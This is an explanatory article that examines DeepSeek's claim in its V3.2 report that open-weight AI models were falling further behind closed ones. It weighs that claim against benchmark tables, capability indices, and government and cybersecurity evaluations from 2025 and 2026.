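# DeepSeek's claim that open-weight AI models are falling further behind closed ones

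## What the DeepSeek-V3.2 report claimed and what it showed

Anyone can download an open-weight large language model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and run the model on their own hardware. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. Outsiders can use a closed (or proprietary) model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. In late 2025 the leading closed models came from the American companies OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Most of the strongest open-weight models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team.

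On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in the accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that open-weight models seemed to be falling further behind closed ones. DeepSeek was the company that had done most to suggest the opposite. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* that the release of its model R1 in January 2025 briefly convinced a lot of people that China had caught up, or nearly caught up, with the American laboratories.

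R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, DeepSeek made it by training an existing model, V3, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. V3.2 is a hybrid, so users can switch the reasoning on or off. DeepSeek also trained it for agentic tasks, in which a model works over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a search engine. Most of the evidence about reasoning and agentic skills comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

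### The wording of the claim

In the first paragraph of the introduction, Liu and colleagues write that the gap between open-weight models (they say "open-source") and closed ones "appears to be widening". Open-weight models had kept improving in recent months, but the performance of closed ones "has accelerated at a significantly steeper rate", making them increasingly superior "in complex tasks". Liu and colleagues blame open-weight models' inefficient way of handling long texts, too little computing power for the later stages of training, and weak agent skills.

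The report does not date the months or define a complex task. It cites seven models in support: MiniMax M2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 on the open side, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 on the closed side. Those citations establish who released what in 2025, but the report never compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one on the same tests over time. So the claim is an observation by people who test rival models as part of their work, and the report's use of "appears" is appropriate.

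Some readers repeated the claim without its hedge. The Geopolitechs newsletter post *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* describes the gap as "in fact widening". Mowshowitz paraphrased the passage as saying that open models had fallen steadily further behind since R1, a period of most of a year, whereas the report refers only to "the past months".

### The scores in the report

The report contains a large table of scores from around the release date. The rows below show five of its nineteen tests, comparing V3.2 in reasoning mode with the best closed-model score listed. The last column gives scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI. All figures are percentages.

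| Benchmark | What it asks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Best closed score listed | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Short-answer problems from an American school mathematics contest | 93.1 | 95.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 94.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, no tools | Very hard questions written by academic experts | 25.1 | 37.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 23.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Jobs to complete at a computer's command line | 46.4 | 54.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 35.7 |
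| MCP-Mark | Multi-step jobs in outside software such as GitHub or a web browser | 38.0 | 50.9 (GPT-5) | 20.4 |
| SWE Multilingual | Fixes for real software bugs in several programming languages | 70.2 | 68.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 61.1 |

There is hardly any gap left on contest mathematics. V3.2 trails by about 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam and MCP-Mark, and by about 8 on Terminal Bench. It leads by 2 on SWE Multilingual, though Gemini 3 Pro has no score there. The strongest sign of an agentic gap is Kimi K2 Thinking's result on MCP-Mark, in the last column, where it trailed the best closed model by more than 30 points. It also trailed by 21 on Tool-Decathlon, another test of work across many software tools, while V3.2 trailed by only 3.4.

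The table probably understates the best closed scores. It omits GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, although the report's reference list includes the documentation for Opus 4.5. Adding closed models could not lower the best closed score, so the true lead over V3.2 on these tests was at least as large as the one shown.

V3.2's own agentic scores also depend on how the tests were set up. The 46.4 on Terminal Bench came from running the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, because V3.2's way of managing its reasoning did not work with the Terminus framework. In Terminus, with reasoning switched off, it scored 39.3. On MCP-Mark, V3.2 kept rechecking its work until it overran its limit of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which Liu and colleagues think lowered its score.

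A second, smaller experiment produced the most dramatic numbers. DeepSeek had built thousands of artificial agentic tasks for training and tested whether they were hard enough to be useful. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that change with the price of the hotel. A valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. On a random sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the experimental model of September 2025, succeeded 12% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62% for GPT-5. With four attempts per task, V3.2-Exp reached 26% and GPT-5 82%.

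The 50-point difference is far too large to be luck, even with only 50 tasks, but its exact size is unreliable. If each model had one try per task, sampling error alone would give GPT-5's 62% a range of about 49% to 75%. The test also has no score for V3.2 itself, only for a predecessor trained with reinforcement learning for agents only in search and coding.

An agent running on DeepSeek's own model wrote each task, along with its tools, a solution and a checking program, and made it harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in a hundred tries. Removing the others should raise a DeepSeek model's score, but using DeepSeek's own model to make the tasks harder may have produced ones that DeepSeek models are especially bad at. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The experiment is a much better test of whether the tasks were hard enough to train on,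 which is what DeepSeek wanted to know, than of the gap between open-weight and closed models in general.

### How parity and a widening gap can both hold

Liu and colleagues also write that V3.2 "substantially narrows the performance gap" on tool-use tests, and that a second version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reaches "performance parity" with Gemini 3 Pro. The first statement is consistent with the claim that open models are falling further behind, because a gap can widen for months and then shrink when a new open model comes out.

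The parity of Speciale needs a closer look. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and relaxed the penalty for long answers. Its weights are public under the permissive MIT licence, as Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, noted on the day. But in its release note DeepSeek (2025) offered the model only through a temporary service that ran until 15 December, without tool use, so the parity cannot extend to agentic tasks. Even within reasoning it came at a price in length:

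| Benchmark | V3.2-Speciale: score (average output tokens) | Gemini 3 Pro: score (average output tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0 (23,000) | 95.0 (15,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 (45,000) | 83.3 (18,000) |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2701 (77,000) | 2708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85.7 (16,000) | 91.9 (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 30.6 (35,000) | 37.7 (15,000) |

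Liu and colleagues report results on eight tests. Speciale beat Gemini 3 Pro on all four mathematics tests and lost on the other four, narrowly on Codeforces and clearly on the two knowledge-heavy tests mentioned above. It used more tokens than Gemini on every test, from about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many.

That mattered more for time than for money. One tester whose results Mowshowitz collected measured 30 to 40 tokens a second and an average of 47,000 tokens per answer, so a typical answer would take twenty minutes or more. The whole run cost about $3, compared with $35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

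Speciale also reached gold-medal scores in the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads, where DeepSeek again used a lot of compute. For the informatics olympiad, it generated 500 candidate programs per problem, filtered them, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

In the report's conclusion, Liu and colleagues concede that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it. They also concede that it typically needs more tokens to match the quality of a model like Gemini 3 Pro, and that it is still worse at complex tasks, which are the subject of DeepSeek's claim about the widening gap. An open-weight model could match closed ones on tasks where longer thinking leads to a correct answer that someone can check, but it still trailed them on broad knowledge and on much of the long work with tools.

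These results don't show whether the gap was growing, because they come from one table at one date. The 12.9-point lead on MCP-Mark in December 2025 could have followed a lead of 5 points the previous summer, or one of 25. Showing a trend requires scores on the same tests from at least two dates, for the best open and best closed model at each date.

The claim was useful to DeepSeek because it sets up the problem that V3.2 partly solves. But a developer of open-weight models otherwise has little to gain from saying publicly that such models are falling further behind.

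### Early reactions

The scores impressed most people who wrote about them. Raschka put V3.2 on the level of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *What makes DeepSeek-V3.2 so efficient?* (2025) reported on 5 December that V3.2 ranked fifth on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked above it, although in DeepSeek's own table V3.2 beats that model on every agentic test but one.

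Mowshowitz was much less impressed: "In practice all signs are that it underperforms its benchmarks." He had little evidence for this. When he asked readers about their experiences with the model, almost no one replied. The few reports were mostly lukewarm, and several people complained about speed. He granted that some independent tests, especially in mathematics, had confirmed the high scores.

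One explanation in the discussion was that the big closed laboratories had tuned their models for everyday use, which benchmarks capture badly. If that's right, DeepSeek's table understates the gap that users experienced, but a gap at one date still doesn't show that open models were falling further behind. Even Mowshowitz thought that V3.2 had regained some of the lost ground.

Geopolitechs took the passage as a warning to China's open-source developers, and drew the lesson that computing power still decides who leads.

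### What DeepSeek said later

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time it also estimated the gap, writing that the results suggested V4 trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months".

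That sentence is about standard reasoning benchmarks, but commentators applied it to the model as a whole. They thought it was generous to DeepSeek, or at least no cause for celebration. *DeepSeek V4*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, says the gap feels larger. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the sentence as a concession and adds that the gap may be widening.

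DeepSeek did not estimate the gap on agentic work in months, but it published results from a test built from its own engineers' coding jobs. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, passed 67% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, passed 70%. The test had only 30 tasks, so the difference was one task.

The V3.2 report gave scores for only one date, but the V4 report repeats several of the same tests. Comparing the best closed and best open-weight scores in each report shows how the lead changed. The closed lead fell from 7.8 points to 7.2 on Terminal Bench 2.0, from 3.4 to 2.8 on Tool-Decathlon, and from 4.1 to 0.2 on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs. On SWE Multilingual, an open-weight lead of 2.2 points became a closed lead of 0.8.

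Overall, the gap appears to have held steady or shrunk slightly rather than grown. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek chose the rival models both times and ran its own models in different software, and scores on SWE-bench Verified had clustered around 80%. It also covers the five months after the claim, so it does not show whether the gap was widening in the months before.

DeepSeek released a smaller model on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). In its report on the model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company wrote that it was "substantially closing the gap" with closed models on agentic tasks, the opposite of the trend it had described earlier. It reported scores above the top closed systems on two agent tests, Automation-Bench (54.8%) and Agents' Last Exam (31.8%). In cybersecurity, it reported that the model beat the leading open-weight rival, Kimi K3, but that "a measurable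 gap still remains" to the best closed models.

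## How the gap is measured and what general capability indices show

People who track the gap between open-weight and closed models over time count either points or months, and the two can give opposite answers.

### Score gap and time lag

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. The time lag is how long ago a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. The two measures rise and fall together as long as closed models improve at a steady pace, but they can diverge when that pace changes.

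On a hypothetical test, the best closed model's score starts at 100 points, then rises by one point a month in the first year and two points a month in the second.

| | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year one | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| End of year two | 136 | 128 | 8 points | 4 months |

Open-weight models fell further behind closed ones in the second year when the gap is measured in scores, but they caught up when it is measured in time. DeepSeek's December 2025 claim that closed models were improving faster refers to scores, while its April 2026 estimate that V4 was three to six months behind refers to time.

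Neither measure moves smoothly, because both depend on release dates. The score gap jumps when a better closed model comes out and drops when a better open-weight model does. The time lag grows by a day every day until an open-weight model sets a new record. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of late 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

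The lag grows until a new record-setting open-weight model comes out, then drops, so lags measured on release days are lower than the average over all days. If such a model comes out every four months, the average lag is about two months longer than the lag at release.

The time lag is also backward-looking, since it gives the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals. Many people who quote it want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, but the backward lag predicts that only if the lag stays the same. The forward-looking lag, from a closed model's release to the first open-weight model that matches it, can be measured only after the match, so the newest closed models have no figure yet.

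### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are bad at tracking either measure for long because models soon reach the top of the scale and developers rarely test on the same set of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tries to address these problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's overview, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

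The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. If two papers share some students, their results reveal which paper was harder, and the examiner can then put everyone on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do the same with models and benchmarks. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

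score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above.

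The step from 88% to 95% therefore takes as much extra capability as the step from 50% to 73%. This makes it hard to infer much from DeepSeek's two-point deficit on AIME 2025, where all the leading models score above 90%.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula doesn't determine the scale, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. By that rule, a model eight points ahead of another would complete tasks about three times as long.

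The index's main simplification is to describe a model with one number. Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't do this, and, as expected, they find that some results don't fit. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. This matters for DeepSeek's claim because an open-weight model that is excellent at contest mathematics and weak at agentic tasks gets a middling score, so the gap on the index can stay flat while the gap on complex tasks grows.

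### Epoch's estimates from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, before the index existed, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it used the index to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months (given as three in its headline), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Most of this drop probably comes from the method rather than from open-weight models catching up, because the new average goes back to January 2023 and so includes the period that the older estimate described. Epoch counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Even by this standard, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But the gap closed completely for a while in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated on par with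 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The May 2026 estimate covers a much shorter period, from 1 January to 28 May of that year. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

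The average lag was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher outright. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch describes this as slightly larger than the October figure, but it is weak evidence of a trend. The October interval for the lag includes four months, and one estimate averages over almost three years while the other covers five months. The size of a point also differs between the two versions of the index. In October, Epoch illustrated its 7 points with the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which was then about 6 points. In the May version, the same two models are 2.7 points apart, because new results raised o3's score from 144.2 to 147.3 while GPT-5's stayed at 150.

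### The months around DeepSeek's claim

A better test takes all the scores from one version of the index. The rows below use the table Epoch published in May 2026. Under the strict rule, lags are measured from the first closed model with a higher score.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.9) | o1 (142.8) | 3.0 | 34 days |
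| 24 July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version (142.2) | o3-pro (148.1) | 5.9 | 219 days |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, July version (145.8) | o3-pro (148.1) | 2.3 | 100 days |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 7.0 | 229 days |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 | 153 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 | 191 days |

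Between 25 July and 1 December 2025, the score gap tripled and the lag more than doubled. The best closed score rose by 5.3 points, nearly all of it from GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November, while the best open-weight score rose by less than one point. V3.2 still scored slightly below o3, a model from April. This closely matches DeepSeek's description of "the past months".

However, the result depends on the starting date. One day earlier, before Alibaba released the new Qwen3, the gap was already 5.9 points and the lag 219 days, and both had barely changed by December. The score gap more than doubled between R1's release in January and December. Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that open models had fallen steadily behind since R1, is right that they ended further behind but wrong that the decline was steady.

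After December, the gap stayed roughly the same. It was a little smaller on the day Kimi K2.6 came out and a little larger five weeks later. The last row may overstate the gap because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released between those two dates, had no ECI score yet.

The confidence intervals for V3.2 (143.3 to 152.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) overlap, but the gap between the models is more certain than the overlap suggests. Much of the uncertainty is probably shared, since a rerun that raises one recent model's score tends to raise the others too. Epoch's interval for the average gap in 2026 is only four points wide, which supports this. There is no such interval for the change between July and December 2025, and that shift of 4.7 points between two pairs of models could be partly noise.

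Missing models are at least as big a problem. In Epoch's October 2025 table, the highest-scoring open-weight model was the May version of R1, at 139.6, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch warned at the time that the table probably overstated the current gap, because it had too few results for newer open-weight models. Once Qwen3 had a score, the gap for the same month shrank to about 4 points.

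Epoch's May 2026 table also shows how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model first passed it. This took 220 days for o1, 286 for o3 and 256 for GPT-5. On 28 May 2026, 191 days after its release, Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of every open-weight model with a score. Someone who wanted an open-weight model as good as o1, o3 or GPT-5 therefore had to wait seven to nine months, about twice Epoch's headline figure of four months. Part of the difference arises because an open-weight model that falls just short of the closed model's score doesn't count.

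### Indices from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes its own composite scores, and several people have used them to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Their results look much better for open-weight models.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) found that 23 of 324 open-weight models outscored every earlier open-weight model. For each of the 23, the chart shows how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score on the company's Intelligence Index. This lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, fell to a record low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, and was 3.4 months with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that June.

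The peak is doubtful. On this index DeepSeek-V3 equalled Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, but on the ECI it was 6 points above Claude 3 Opus and only three and a half months behind closed models. The results probably differ because this version of the Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models. Older models score low on them, and small differences near the bottom can change the estimated gap by half a year. yaroslavvb warns of this problem for models from 2023, and it may well affect those from 2024 too.

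The chart only has points for release days, so it also leaves out periods when closed models pull ahead and no new open-weight model narrows the gap. On the ECI, most of autumn 2025 was such a period.

Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions, and used the company's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. These are some of his lags at release:

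| Open-weight model | Release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best open-weight model overall, so it doesn't belong in a series on the open-weight frontier. The other four show no clear trend, and they include nothing between January 2025 and 2026, the period in which DeepSeek's claim falls. The two indices again give different gaps for R1. Raschka's 130 days are counted from OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, but on the ECI, R1 had passed that model and trailed only the full o1, by 34 days.

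In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) presented this forecast and then challenged it. When he repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis offered, the average lag was flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

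When 3 December arrived, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count, with 337 points to 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Dborin's second result, which is more useful than the forecast, is that the steady catch-up on the Intelligence Index depended heavily on coding. An index that gave coding less weight would have shown less catch-up or even a widening gap. This doesn't straightforwardly support DeepSeek's claim, since coding includes much of the complex work on which DeepSeek thought closed models were pulling away.

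### The British government's estimate of December 2025

In the same month as DeepSeek's claim, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over the previous two years and stood at four to eight months (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025).

Both ends of that range are based on outside data. The four-month figure is based on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index than the one yaroslavvb used. The eight-month figure, which the institute calls an upper bound, is based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. The institute suggests that the two figures may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open-weight models may struggle more with long agentic tasks.

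Both this statement and DeepSeek's could be true, because they cover different periods. The institute found that the gap had been narrowing for a year and a half up to January 2025. It wrote that since then, the size of the gap had varied with the test. The gap could easily have narrowed over two years overall but widened in the last few months.

The institute's method would also have been slow to show such a change. The institute measured the time from the release of each leading closed model to the release of the first open-weight model that matched it. Closed models that nobody had matched by the third quarter of 2025 appear in its charts as dotted lines without a number. If closed models pulled away that autumn, the longer waits could enter the figures only after open-weight models had caught up, which took until April 2026 for GPT-5 on the ECI.

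## What private, agentic and cybersecurity tests show

DeepSeek's claim was about complex tasks, which make up only part of a general index. Tests of long agentic work and cybersecurity are closer to what DeepSeek meant, as are private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished so that developers can't easily train on them.

### Private and public benchmarks

In May 2026 the developers of WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The comparison is the most direct independent support for DeepSeek's claim.

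The method uses score thresholds, spaced five percentage points apart on most benchmarks. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reached several thresholds that R1 then reached on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months for each. If the same two models share several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of them counts. The developers date each gap to the day it closed and draw a smoothed curve through about 110 points.

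This method measures how old the gaps are when open-weight models close them, which is not quite the same as how far the models lag. A model that passes several thresholds at once closes old gaps along with recent ones. For example, one data point for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months, but the model was less than ten months behind the frontier on that test. The method therefore tends to give higher figures than a lag measured on release day.

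Most of the known errors also make the gap look too large:

- If nobody tested the first open-weight model able to reach a threshold, the clock runs on until a later model gets there. The developers rejected thresholds where this seemed likely, but they left most of those decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. They overruled it only to accept points that it had thrown out.
- The first model over a threshold often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky early.
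- To keep their questions secret, several people who run private benchmarks use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, and those companies sometimes run the models with small faults.
- OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed developers may have seen some questions from the ARC-AGI puzzles when their models took the test.

The last two errors mainly affect private benchmarks, so the true difference between private and public results is probably smaller than the study suggests. It is also hard to separate the effect of privacy from that of subject matter, because the gap was largest in reasoning and all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

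The upward trend is harder to dismiss, because hosting faults and luck would have to have got worse since January 2025 to produce it. Missing models could have contributed, though, since by May 2026 METR had not published a result for any Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

Training on benchmark-like tasks is probably one reason public and private results differ. Questions may leak into the training data, or a developer may keep whichever version of a model scores best on a well-known test. A developer can also build thousands of practice tasks in the same format and use them for reinforcement learning. This raises the score more than it raises general skill. It also raises scores on private tests to some extent, since a model can practise a type of task without seeing the questions. WeirdML's developers speculate that the big closed laboratories depend less on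 such tasks because they have more business customers and more feedback from real use, which would make the gap in everyday work even larger than on private benchmarks.

They had made a first version of the argument in the summer of 2025, using only WeirdML. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it on that test. They concluded, from what they called very little data, that the gap was not shrinking.

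### The American government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compares Chinese models with American ones. This is close to comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because the leading Chinese models it has tested were open-weight. CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on its own cloud servers, which avoids faulty hosting.

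In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model was furthest behind on software engineering and cybersecurity. On 12 December, eleven days after DeepSeek's claim, CAISI published a similar result for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored within a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

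CAISI's December results include older models, so they also allow a rough check of the trend. The table compares the best scores among tested models released by the end of May 2025 with the best among those released by mid-November.

| Test | Closed and open-weight, May 2025 | Gap | Closed and open-weight, November 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | 46.9 and 35.5 | 11.4 | 73.5 and 49.5 | 24.0 |
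| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 66.7 and 36.0 | 30.7 | 66.7 and 50.5 | 16.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 66.7 and 44.6 | 22.1 | 66.7 and 56.2 | 10.5 |

The gap doubled on one test and roughly halved on the other two. But CAISI included no closed model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August, so the November gaps are minimums. Including Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro (released in November) could have widened them.

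CAISI (2026) then judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. It combined 16 benchmarks using a form of item response theory. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which sounds like a steady lag rather than a growing one. But it drew one straight trend line for each country, and such lines would hide a change over a few months like the one DeepSeek described.

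Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggested a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June under its international name Z.ai, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Yet it was barely ahead of V4 Pro on most tests, and slightly behind on two. Some of the improvement may have come from a change of tests. In July, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had scored 46% in May, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. ARC-AGI-2 had been the only current test in one of five equally weighted subjects.

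The size of GLM-5.2's deficit depended enormously on the test:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard security exercises) | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

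Measured by the odds of success, GPT-5.5's advantage is about twofold on GPQA Diamond and fivefold on PortBench. The gap in points is nine times as large on PortBench as on GPQA Diamond, but this exaggerates the difference because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

Secrecy may affect how large a gap a test shows, but the test's difficulty and whether developers compete on it probably matter too. The private PortBench shows a larger gap than the public SWE-bench Verified, though both test software engineering. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, and its gap is nearly as large as PortBench's. CAISI built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and DeepSeek reported neither in its V4 results.

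CAISI's choice of tests is open to criticism. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and as of May CAISI had not published a detailed description of it. CAISI also answers to politicians. President Trump ordered the evaluations in his AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first one by declaring that "American AI dominates". In CAISI's favour, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

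### Cybersecurity

The British evidence points towards a shrinking lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had given six to ten months. The figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

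The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

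Two models can perform similarly on short tasks and very differently on long ones, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. A model with a 98% chance of getting past each of 32 steps would finish about half its runs, while one with a 95% chance would finish about a fifth. This is a simplification, since a model can retry a step.

Even so, AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. Only the second problem would be the kind of general agentic weakness DeepSeek described.

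Closed models could still have been pulling away even though the lag was shorter. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen, and a backward-looking lag could not yet reflect them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later in July, Moonshot's new model reached step 17 of the long simulation on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that each month now contained more progress.

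The security company Irregular was more optimistic about one set of long exercises. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these exercises at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. This lag is short, but it covers only the first successes and leaves out closed models' later progress.

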